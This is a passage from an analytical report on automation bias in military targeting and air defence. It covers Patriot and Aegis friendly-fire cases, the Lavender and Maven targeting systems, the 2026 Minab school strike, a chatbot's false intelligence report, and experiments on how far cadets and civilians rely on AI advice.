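Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, while a US Patriot battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, reports that as the second jet began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

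The jet's identification equipment had a fault the airmen didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of which aircraft were in the area.

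A minute is fairly long in air defence. In the earlier example, it was enough time for an operator to repeat the query and call a neighbouring unit. But this crew had poor links to other units, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the jet's changing flight path would probably have led the software to relabel it. But if the jet had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

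It isn't clear which mode the battery was in. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. If this was one of those incidents, the crew formally made the decision but added almost nothing to the software's judgment.

The board listed eight contributory factors. One was that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. McCarthy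 (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, explains that an accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly. Here only the jet's identification equipment had broken; the software applied its criteria, the battery crew followed their rules and the airmen flew the published route.

The crew made a commission error, but it is less clear that they showed automation bias, because they had no evidence against the label and the missing reply seemed to confirm it. The over-reliance is clearer in the Army's training, which taught crews to trust a label with such broad criteria.

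### The battery that an American jet attacked

Two days later, equipment in a US F-16 warned its pilot that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

Accounts differ on how much Patriot was to blame. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says the battery mistakenly tracked the jet, and CBS News evidently counted the case among Patriot's failures to tell friend from enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes it only as a US aircraft firing on a battery believed to be an enemy missile system. Without knowing the battery's mode, how it labelled the jet or how long anyone had to decide, the incident is poor evidence about Patriot crews. It is better evidence about the pilot, whose equipment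 correctly warned him that a radar had targeted him, but who assumed that the radar was an enemy's.

A television reporter was with that battery. His station's coverage, quoted in the same press report, described operators who saw incoming ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real. Some Patriot crews therefore had reason to doubt their equipment before the next loss.

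### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before a battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. The tactical director, who ran the engagement from the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries prepared to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. Hawley writes that the reported missile was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

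Central Command instead found that one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and that a command centre then designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary doesn't explain how the operators mistook a jet for something much faster.

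If Central Command is right, people believed a false report and decided to fire, which is a commission error. If Hawley is right, the tactical director gave an order without realising that it would make a battery fire. More doubt about the report could have prevented either mistake, but in Hawley's version the director would also have avoided the mistake by knowing which mode the batteries were in.

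In Central Command's version, the second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, but its value as evidence depended on what had caused the first error. Suppose that after one report a real missile and a false alarm are equally likely. A second battery would also report a missile nine times in ten if the missile is real, but only one time in ten if the first report was an independent false alarm. A second report would then make a real missile nine times as likely as a false alarm. But if the same interference or software fault affects both batteries, a false alarm may produce a second report just as often as a real missile does. In that case, the second report would make everyone more confident without changing the even chances.

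An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

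### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the nine did any damage. They also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so about one in five of their 11 engagements was a mistake.

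The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Identification equipment performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war in which the coalition flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

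That ratio affects whether a track that doesn't reply to an identification query is more likely to be a friendly aircraft or a missile. Missiles never reply. Suppose that friendly aircraft fail to reply one time in 100. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for each missile, there are 40 silent aircraft for each missile, so a silent track is probably a friend. With only ten friendly aircraft for each missile, there is one silent aircraft for every ten missiles, so a silent track is probably a missile. In 2003, the other evidence, mainly the flight path, had to be very strong to justify firing, and the criteria that the Tornado met were not strong enough.

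The protocol that failed in Iraq might therefore be right for a war in which missiles arrive by the hundred. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley thinks that a saturation attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the system too little in such an attack could be overwhelmed.

Long quiet periods made supervision harder. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very bad at this kind of vigilance and that no army should expect them to sustain it.

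### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The USS Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, it was fighting Iranian vessels when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later analysis, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew instead reported a military aircraft descending. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people at the display thought an F-14 fighter was coming down to attack them.

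The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had suggested that one might come that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark. They may have interpreted what they saw on the screen to match what they expected.

Simple over-trust can't explain this case. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the data, the airliner's passengers would have lived had the crew relied on Aegis more. Teaching the crew to distrust the system would not have helped. Automatic fire might even have been safer that day, provided its criteria excluded an aircraft the system had identified as civilian.

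In their paper on West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes crew's behaviour as algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the crew rejected a correct output. That probably goes too far, since the earlier comparison of Patriot and Aegis describes a crew that did not seem to recognise the information at all. Misreading a climbing track as a descending one is different from rejecting the system's output. Navy-sponsored research on decisions under stress pointed to the design of the Aegis display and to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief.

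That research also qualifies the claim that the machine was right and the people were wrong. Correct data are of little use if a crew in battle can't read them reliably. In the luggage-screening experiments, time pressure made people worse at judging an image even when they had no automated aid. Better-calibrated trust would not fix such mistakes, though a clearer display might.

### USS Gettysburg

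In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook American jets for cruise missiles that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were firing at ships in the Red Sea. It launched two interceptors at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their aircraft carrier. One destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed just behind a second jet.

The Navy's inquiry blamed a long series of failures. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that both jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The inquiry also cited "expectation and false belief" that the identification equipment and Link 16, the data network connecting ships and aircraft, were working properly. Both had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up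 Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the identification system was down, and the Navy later found that related software problems affected other ships too.

A track's failure to reply means much less when the ship's equipment is faulty. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies and there are ten friendly aircraft for each missile, a silent track is five times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. If the equipment misses only one reply in 100, the same track is probably a missile. A crew that wrongly believes its equipment works will therefore misinterpret a silent track, even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

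This case is a documented example of over-reliance on automated identification, but not of a failure of automatic fire. The inquiry treated the shot as the captain's decision and called it wrong given all the information available to him. Other causes had little to do with automation. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. A helicopter landing had also forced it to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. After the first report of the engagement, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

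### Does training explain the Army's and the Navy's errors?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army, which operated Patriot, and the Navy, which operated the Vincennes, had similar machines but governed them differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews with rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, which they could do by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that identification equipment might malfunction. In their view, Army policy favoured the machine's decisions while Navy policy favoured people's, and each service's accidents reflected the kind of decision its policy favoured.

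Three shootdowns are too few to show which service did better, because three incidents can't split more evenly than two to one between two services. A useful comparison would need the number of friendly tracks that each service's crews handled correctly. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in 2003. With that many chances, even a tiny error rate would produce a few shootdowns.

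The kinds of error are slightly more informative. But if each shootdown was equally likely to come from trusting a machine that was wrong or misreading one that was right, whichever service was involved, all three would still match the theory by chance one time in eight. Kahn and colleagues also chose the incidents knowing how they had turned out, and the F/A-18 case fits the theory less well if Hawley's account of it is correct.

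The crews faced different situations, too. One Patriot battery was partly cut off from its headquarters and watching for missiles in a sky full of friendly jets, while the Vincennes was in a battle at sea. It isn't at all clear that a Navy crew would have spared the Tornado. The 1991 manual told sailors to get as many units as possible to examine a contact that didn't reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. The Patriot crew did much the same. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, which may have influenced it, so it can't show how the Navy had trained that crew.

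The Gettysburg incident is a fairer test of how Kahn and colleagues describe the Army and Navy, because they published their comparison a month before the ship fired. The captain made the decision, as their description of the Navy would predict, but his crew had assumed that failing equipment was working, which is the kind of mistake Kahn and colleagues associate with the Army.

Kahn and colleagues' criticism of the Army is better supported than their comparison of it with the Navy. The Royal Air Force board and the Defense Science Board both criticised training that told Patriot crews to trust the system, and Hawley had warned of the danger 11 years earlier. This evidence doesn't depend on the Navy having done better. Kahn and colleagues conclude that accidents remain possible under either service's approach. Researchers could test whether training caused the difference by showing crews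 from both services the same recorded tracks, including some with wrong labels and some with missing identification replies, and counting the errors each crew caught.

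## What happens to human approval when targets come by the hundred?

A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so staff who plan strikes on buildings don't usually face the time limit that an incoming missile sets for an air-defence crew. But decision-support software can propose more buildings in a day than the staff can examine. A person may still approve every strike but give each one less attention, which in effect shifts more of the decision to the software without anyone ordering it.

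### Twenty reviewers and a thousand targets

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, and each proposed target goes to one of them. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. If analysts working by hand propose 100 targets a day, a reviewer can spend 144 minutes on each. If new software raises the number to 1,000, the time falls to 14.4 minutes. If the headquarters then moves 15 reviewers to other work, the remaining five have 3.6 minutes per target under the same approval rule.

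Suppose that 5% of the proposals are wrong, so the 1,000 include 50 places that nobody should attack. With 14.4 minutes per proposal, reviewers might catch 80% of the errors and approve 10 wrong targets. With 3.6 minutes, they might catch 20% and approve 40. These catch rates are guesses, but a drop when reviewers have less time is consistent with the uncrewed-vehicle experiment described earlier.

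Extra time helps only if reviewers can learn something the software didn't know. If the software proposes a building because a database wrongly lists it as a barracks, a reviewer who looks it up in the same database will find a barracks, however long the search takes. The last column below assumes that 30 of the 50 errors come from a shared, outdated database and that reviewers can catch only the other 20:

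| Reviewers | Minutes per target | Share of catchable errors caught | Wrong approvals if all 50 errors are catchable | Wrong approvals if 30 come from the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 20% | 40 | 46 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 80% | 10 | 34 |
| 40 | 28.8 | 90% | 5 | 32 |

Increasing the reviewers from five to 20 prevents 30 wrong approvals in the first case but only 12 in the second. If all 50 errors came from the database, reviewers would approve all 50 in every row.

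### Lavender

The best-known account of approval at this pace comes from Gaza. In April 2024, *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, described a system of that name that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the outlet's description of these reviewers as a "rubber stamp".

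At 20 seconds a name, one reviewer could check 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. By the officers' account, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman on the list, because they assumed the armed wings had no women. A wrongly marked man would pass. If the software mostly marked men, even a conscientious reviewer would catch almost none of its errors.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software sorted information about people, but they disagree about how much the analysts added. The officers were anonymous, and the military had its reputation to protect. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and what other evidence they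 opened would help settle the matter more than further testimony from either side.

Abraham's sources also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Under a rule like that, many civilians would die even if every label were correct, so Gaza's civilian death toll can't show how often the labels were wrong.

### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they did so with the help of the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system. The software company Palantir built Maven, which also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Maven and Claude together helped generate and prioritise targets.

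The same commentary calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one person made all the decisions in a row, starting when the war did, but many people worked at once and they began earlier. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack.

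If "a matter of days" meant three, the 20 reviewers in the example would have had 43 minutes per target. But the review had five stages, handled by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. With four people at each stage, each would have had less than nine minutes per target. The real number of reviewers isn't public, so nobody outside the military can work out how long each target actually got. It was probably more than 86 seconds and much less than the staff would normally have had.

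The pace later slowed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If staffing stayed constant, reviewers would have had, on average, roughly three times as long per target over those 38 days as for the first day's list.

Planners hit so much at once because surprise is lost after the first day and an air-defence site left standing can shoot back, but those reasons apply to some targets much more than others. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". If he is right, and the second 500 targets on a list add little, dropping or postponing them would give reviewers twice as long for each of the first 500 while giving up almost no military advantage.

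### What investigators found about Minab

On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156. Press reports still give higher numbers, up to the "nearly 200" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Airwars' figure has the strongest support because it is based on names and differs by only one from the prosecutor's revised total.

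The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March, US military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the Minab strike. They submitted their report in April, but the Pentagon hadn't published it by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was to blame. The details of the inquiry below therefore come from unnamed people who know its contents.

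The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US targeting database still listed the site as military. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted this in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times reports that the tool had no link to the targeting database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the record. A more automated replacement for the database is years behind schedule.

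Anyone comparing old and new satellite pictures could have seen that walls and separate entrances now divided the school from the base, and that there was a playground with sports markings. But targeting officials were reportedly using images seven years old. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

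The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage of review. Five reviewers who each independently caught 80% of errors would together miss about one wrong target in 3,000. If all five rely on the same record, they miss every error it contains, and each signature may make the next reviewer more confident. The matching Patriot reports in 2003 may have had the same weakness.

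Two checks might have brought in fresh information. One was target vetting, an optional process in which officials recheck the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement among analysts. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". It is unclear whether Central Command used it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The other check was the command's team for reducing civilian harm, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one. Nobody on the team looked at the Minab site before the strike.

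### How much of this was Maven's doing?

On present evidence, the label was wrong because analysts failed to update a record and other people believed it. Armies trusted old files long before they had AI, and doing so isn't automation bias as defined here. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

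The claims about AI are weaker and differ from one another. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, says Maven recommended the school as a target, but also describes AI's role as unresolved. Albergotti's sources, who spoke in March before most of the inquiry's findings had leaked, thought the compound had come from a list the military had compiled over decades. They said AI mainly helped with unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true, because software can move a site up a strike list that people wrote years earlier. The New Indian Express concludes that nothing reported so far shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school.

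Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have worsened the effects of the faulty intelligence through scale, even if it did not create that intelligence. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without Maven. If a slower staff could have prepared only 300 targets from a list of 1,000 for the first day, and Minab was no more important than the others, it would have had a 30% chance of being included. But planners may have ranked a Revolutionary Guard naval base near the top, in which case they would have struck it anyway, possibly after a longer review.

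The third claim is closest to the subject of this report. Bloomberg found that some military personnel expected Maven to spot inconsistent or outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If reviewers assumed the record was current because Maven hadn't flagged it, they made an omission error by relying on a check that Palantir says it wasn't responsible for. That would be over-reliance even though Maven gave no wrong advice about the building's history. However, the reporting doesn't establish that the personnel who expected Maven to catch such problems were the ones who reviewed Minab.

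Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of September 2026. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. Officials say it also doesn't select or remove targets by itself, so a flag has an effect only if a person acts on it.

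### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a near miss from the same war, which Ynet recounts in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

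Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a boarding might not have led to fighting, but the error clearly risked a much larger disaster. CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

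Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who could have checked the answer against the manifest. But as Keating also notes, CNN's report doesn't explain how the analyst used the chatbot to reach the conclusion, so we can't tell what checking took place. The description fits the officials who received the report less well, because they seem not to have known at first that AI had helped produce it, and they treated it like any other report in that format. They trusted the analyst and the format, so training them to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped unless someone had told them where the conclusion came from.

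Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources even before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said the government has no single standard for checking AI output.

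Human review worked here, but only just. One reason may be that boarding a Chinese ship is rare and obviously dangerous, so senior people had reason to re-examine the report. A single building on a list of 1,000 doesn't get that attention. The case is also a poor guide to how often such errors get through, because a false report that nobody re-examined would not have become a news story.

### Could automated checks have caught these errors?

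The Minab strike also supports an argument for more automation. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of online activity. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can, and that even an internet search might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. The War on the Rocks commentary goes further and proposes an AI "red team" that would generate arguments against each recommendation.

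An automated check could help the five reviewers who have 3.6 minutes per target and approve 40 of the 50 wrong ones. If the check flags 80% of the wrong targets and 10% of the correct ones, it produces 40 true flags and 95 false ones. If the reviewers spend all their time on those 135 targets, they have about 27 minutes for each. If they catch 80% of the flagged errors, eight get through, along with the ten that the check missed. The number of wrong targets approved falls from 40 to 18 without any extra staff. The 95 false flags would each delay a legitimate strike, but for most buildings a short delay does little harm.

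This works only if the check uses information that doesn't come from the targeting database. A second program that reads the same record will confirm the first one's result, and so will a red team that debates law and strategy but accepts that the building is a barracks. In the ship case, the check would have had to go back to the manifest, because software that examined only the finished report would have found it properly formatted.

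The outside source also has to be right. It would have been for this school, but many clinics, shelters and homes have no website, and families who flee the fighting may move into a building that every map labels a warehouse. An enemy who knew about the check could list a headquarters as a school. Planners who trusted the listing would then spare a real target, and if they learned to distrust such listings, they might dismiss one for a real school.

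False flags have to be fairly rare for the check to work well. If it flagged half of the correct targets instead of a tenth, the reviewers would face 515 flags and have seven minutes for each. They might then clear flags as routinely as they had approved targets. Nobody has published the rate of false flags for the new version of Maven, and without it we can't tell how much the September changes will help. Adding AI also may not make strikes safer overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that the early use of AI in American strikes in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, although that alone doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

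Reviewers also have to keep looking for errors that the check misses. Even before Maven had these new functions, some reviewers expected it to find stale intelligence, and now they have better grounds for expecting it. In the example, nobody examines the 865 targets without a flag, and ten of those are wrong. Missing those ten may be acceptable if it means catching more of the other wrong targets, but commanders should know that they are making this trade, particularly if the ten are mostly places that leave no trace on the internet.

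Finally, the warning has to reach someone with the authority and time to remove the target, and someone then has to correct the targeting database. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change at Minab, as the automated check is supposed to do, but recorded it in a tool that had no link to that database. A flag in Maven is more visible to planners than the analyst's note was. But if nobody updates the database, it will still label the building a naval facility the next time someone draws up a target list.

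## Are soldiers less prone to over-reliance, and what reduces it?

After the Minab strike, the Pentagon and Palantir changed the software. Armed forces can also train the people who check its output, and change when and how those people see its advice. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age, though nobody has shown that their training was the reason. Some ways of presenting advice also reduce over-reliance, but the best-tested ones take more time than an air-defence crew may have.

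### Friend or enemy in seven seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by shape and practised on five images without a time limit. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft with some features hidden. After most answers, an adviser suggested "friendly" or "enemy", and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

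Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. Horowitz and Kahn also combined measures of each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners trust it too much, and people who know it well are better at judging when to check it.

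The fall at the top is less certain than the 16% figure suggests, because that appears to be the model's value for a score of 1. Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the same equation gives roughly 19%. Switching also doesn't always mean over-reliance, since people who switch after correct advice have used it well. Participants who did badly during practice provide better evidence of calibrated reliance. When they changed an answer, they ended up right about half the time if they had little AI background and nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot.

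### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought officers who expect to fight at high speed might defer to software more, or their training might make them more careful.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
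| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer, in all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, in the comparison of types of adviser | 6.5% | 11.6% |

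In the "easier" rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9%), but the AI's advice was right in about half of them. The second row better measures how often wrong advice misled people, because it leaves out the rounds where the AI was right and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The gap in that row is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

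The last two rows measure how often people switched answers, which isn't a measure of over-reliance because it includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The 14% and 23% cover every round with advice, easy or hard, from an AI or a human. The 6.5% and 11.6% come from a comparison of how people responded to each type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues don't explain why these rates are only about half the first pair. In both pairs, the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the civilians.

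The third row is doubtful evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 rounds, out of perhaps 260 in which the AI was right. If they had overruled the AI in all 229, their first answer must have been wrong in more than four-fifths of the rounds with right advice, yet they got 77% right in practice. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower, and it could differ between the two groups.

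The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Testing is a good reason to trust a system, so this is what calibrated reliance should look like. Favoring the "tested" adviser couldn't improve the cadets' scores, because it was by design no more accurate than the other one.

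### Was it the training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored much higher than the civilians on AI background. But people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether they were cadets or civilians, so general knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be what protected the cadets. The cadets also followed human analysts about as often as the AI, so they may have been more reluctant to change an answer.

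The civilians had good reason to be easily persuaded, since they got 52% right in practice on a task where guessing gets 50%. Someone who is guessing should take almost any advice, while someone who is right three times in four should be harder to persuade. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, since about one guesser in five gets at least four right.

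The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is reasonable, but the gap makes it harder to separate the effects of being at West Point from the effects of answering later. The cadets were also more often men (72%, against 43% of the civilians), and they all came from one academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

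The main limitation is that cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the academy may select people who are already careful with advice rather than teach them to be. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence. Horowitz told the publication that the results suggest such training could work, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

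Cadets aren't yet officers, and no lives depend on their answers to a survey. A sergeant on a battery's night shift may have had less schooling in AI, less sleep and more reason to fear a missile. The study also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants never had a chance to catch something the AI had failed to flag.

### Practice with a system that fails

The evidence that practising with AI failures reduces over-reliance is promising but limited. Tao's nuclear-crisis survey supports the practice, but couldn't show whether people who had seen the AI fail learned to examine its warnings or only to ignore them. A good exercise would therefore mix false warnings with real ones, so that ignoring every warning also counted as failing, and reveal to the crew afterwards which were which.

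Ordinary experience doesn't have the same effect, because a reliable system rarely fails where the user can see it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, presumably knew more about the company's Autopilot than most drivers, but Kahn and colleagues' 2024 case studies describe how he grew so comfortable when testing it that he missed exits while dealing with emails and calls.

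Kahn and colleagues recommend that users meet a standard of understanding before they operate automated systems. Tesla gave drivers new functions through software updates, with a written summary they could skip and no test. The Army did drill its Patriot crews, but the drills were rote and taught them to trust the machine.

A test could also show who needs more practice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* describes two online experiments in which people who over-relied on an AI in the first half usually did so in the second half too. But in one experiment, people's behaviour in an opening session without a countdown did not predict what they did later. Those participants also kept working faster after the countdown was removed. An army should therefore test its crews under time pressure but also give them slower exercises, or they may keep rushing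 even when they have time to check.

Accountability is another remedy that takes no time during an engagement. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and her colleagues found fewer omission and commission errors among people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Making people answer for a separate tracking task didn't help. It therefore matters what an army asks its operators to justify. If they have to write a report when they reject a label but not when they approve one, approving becomes the easier choice.

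### Answering before the advice appears

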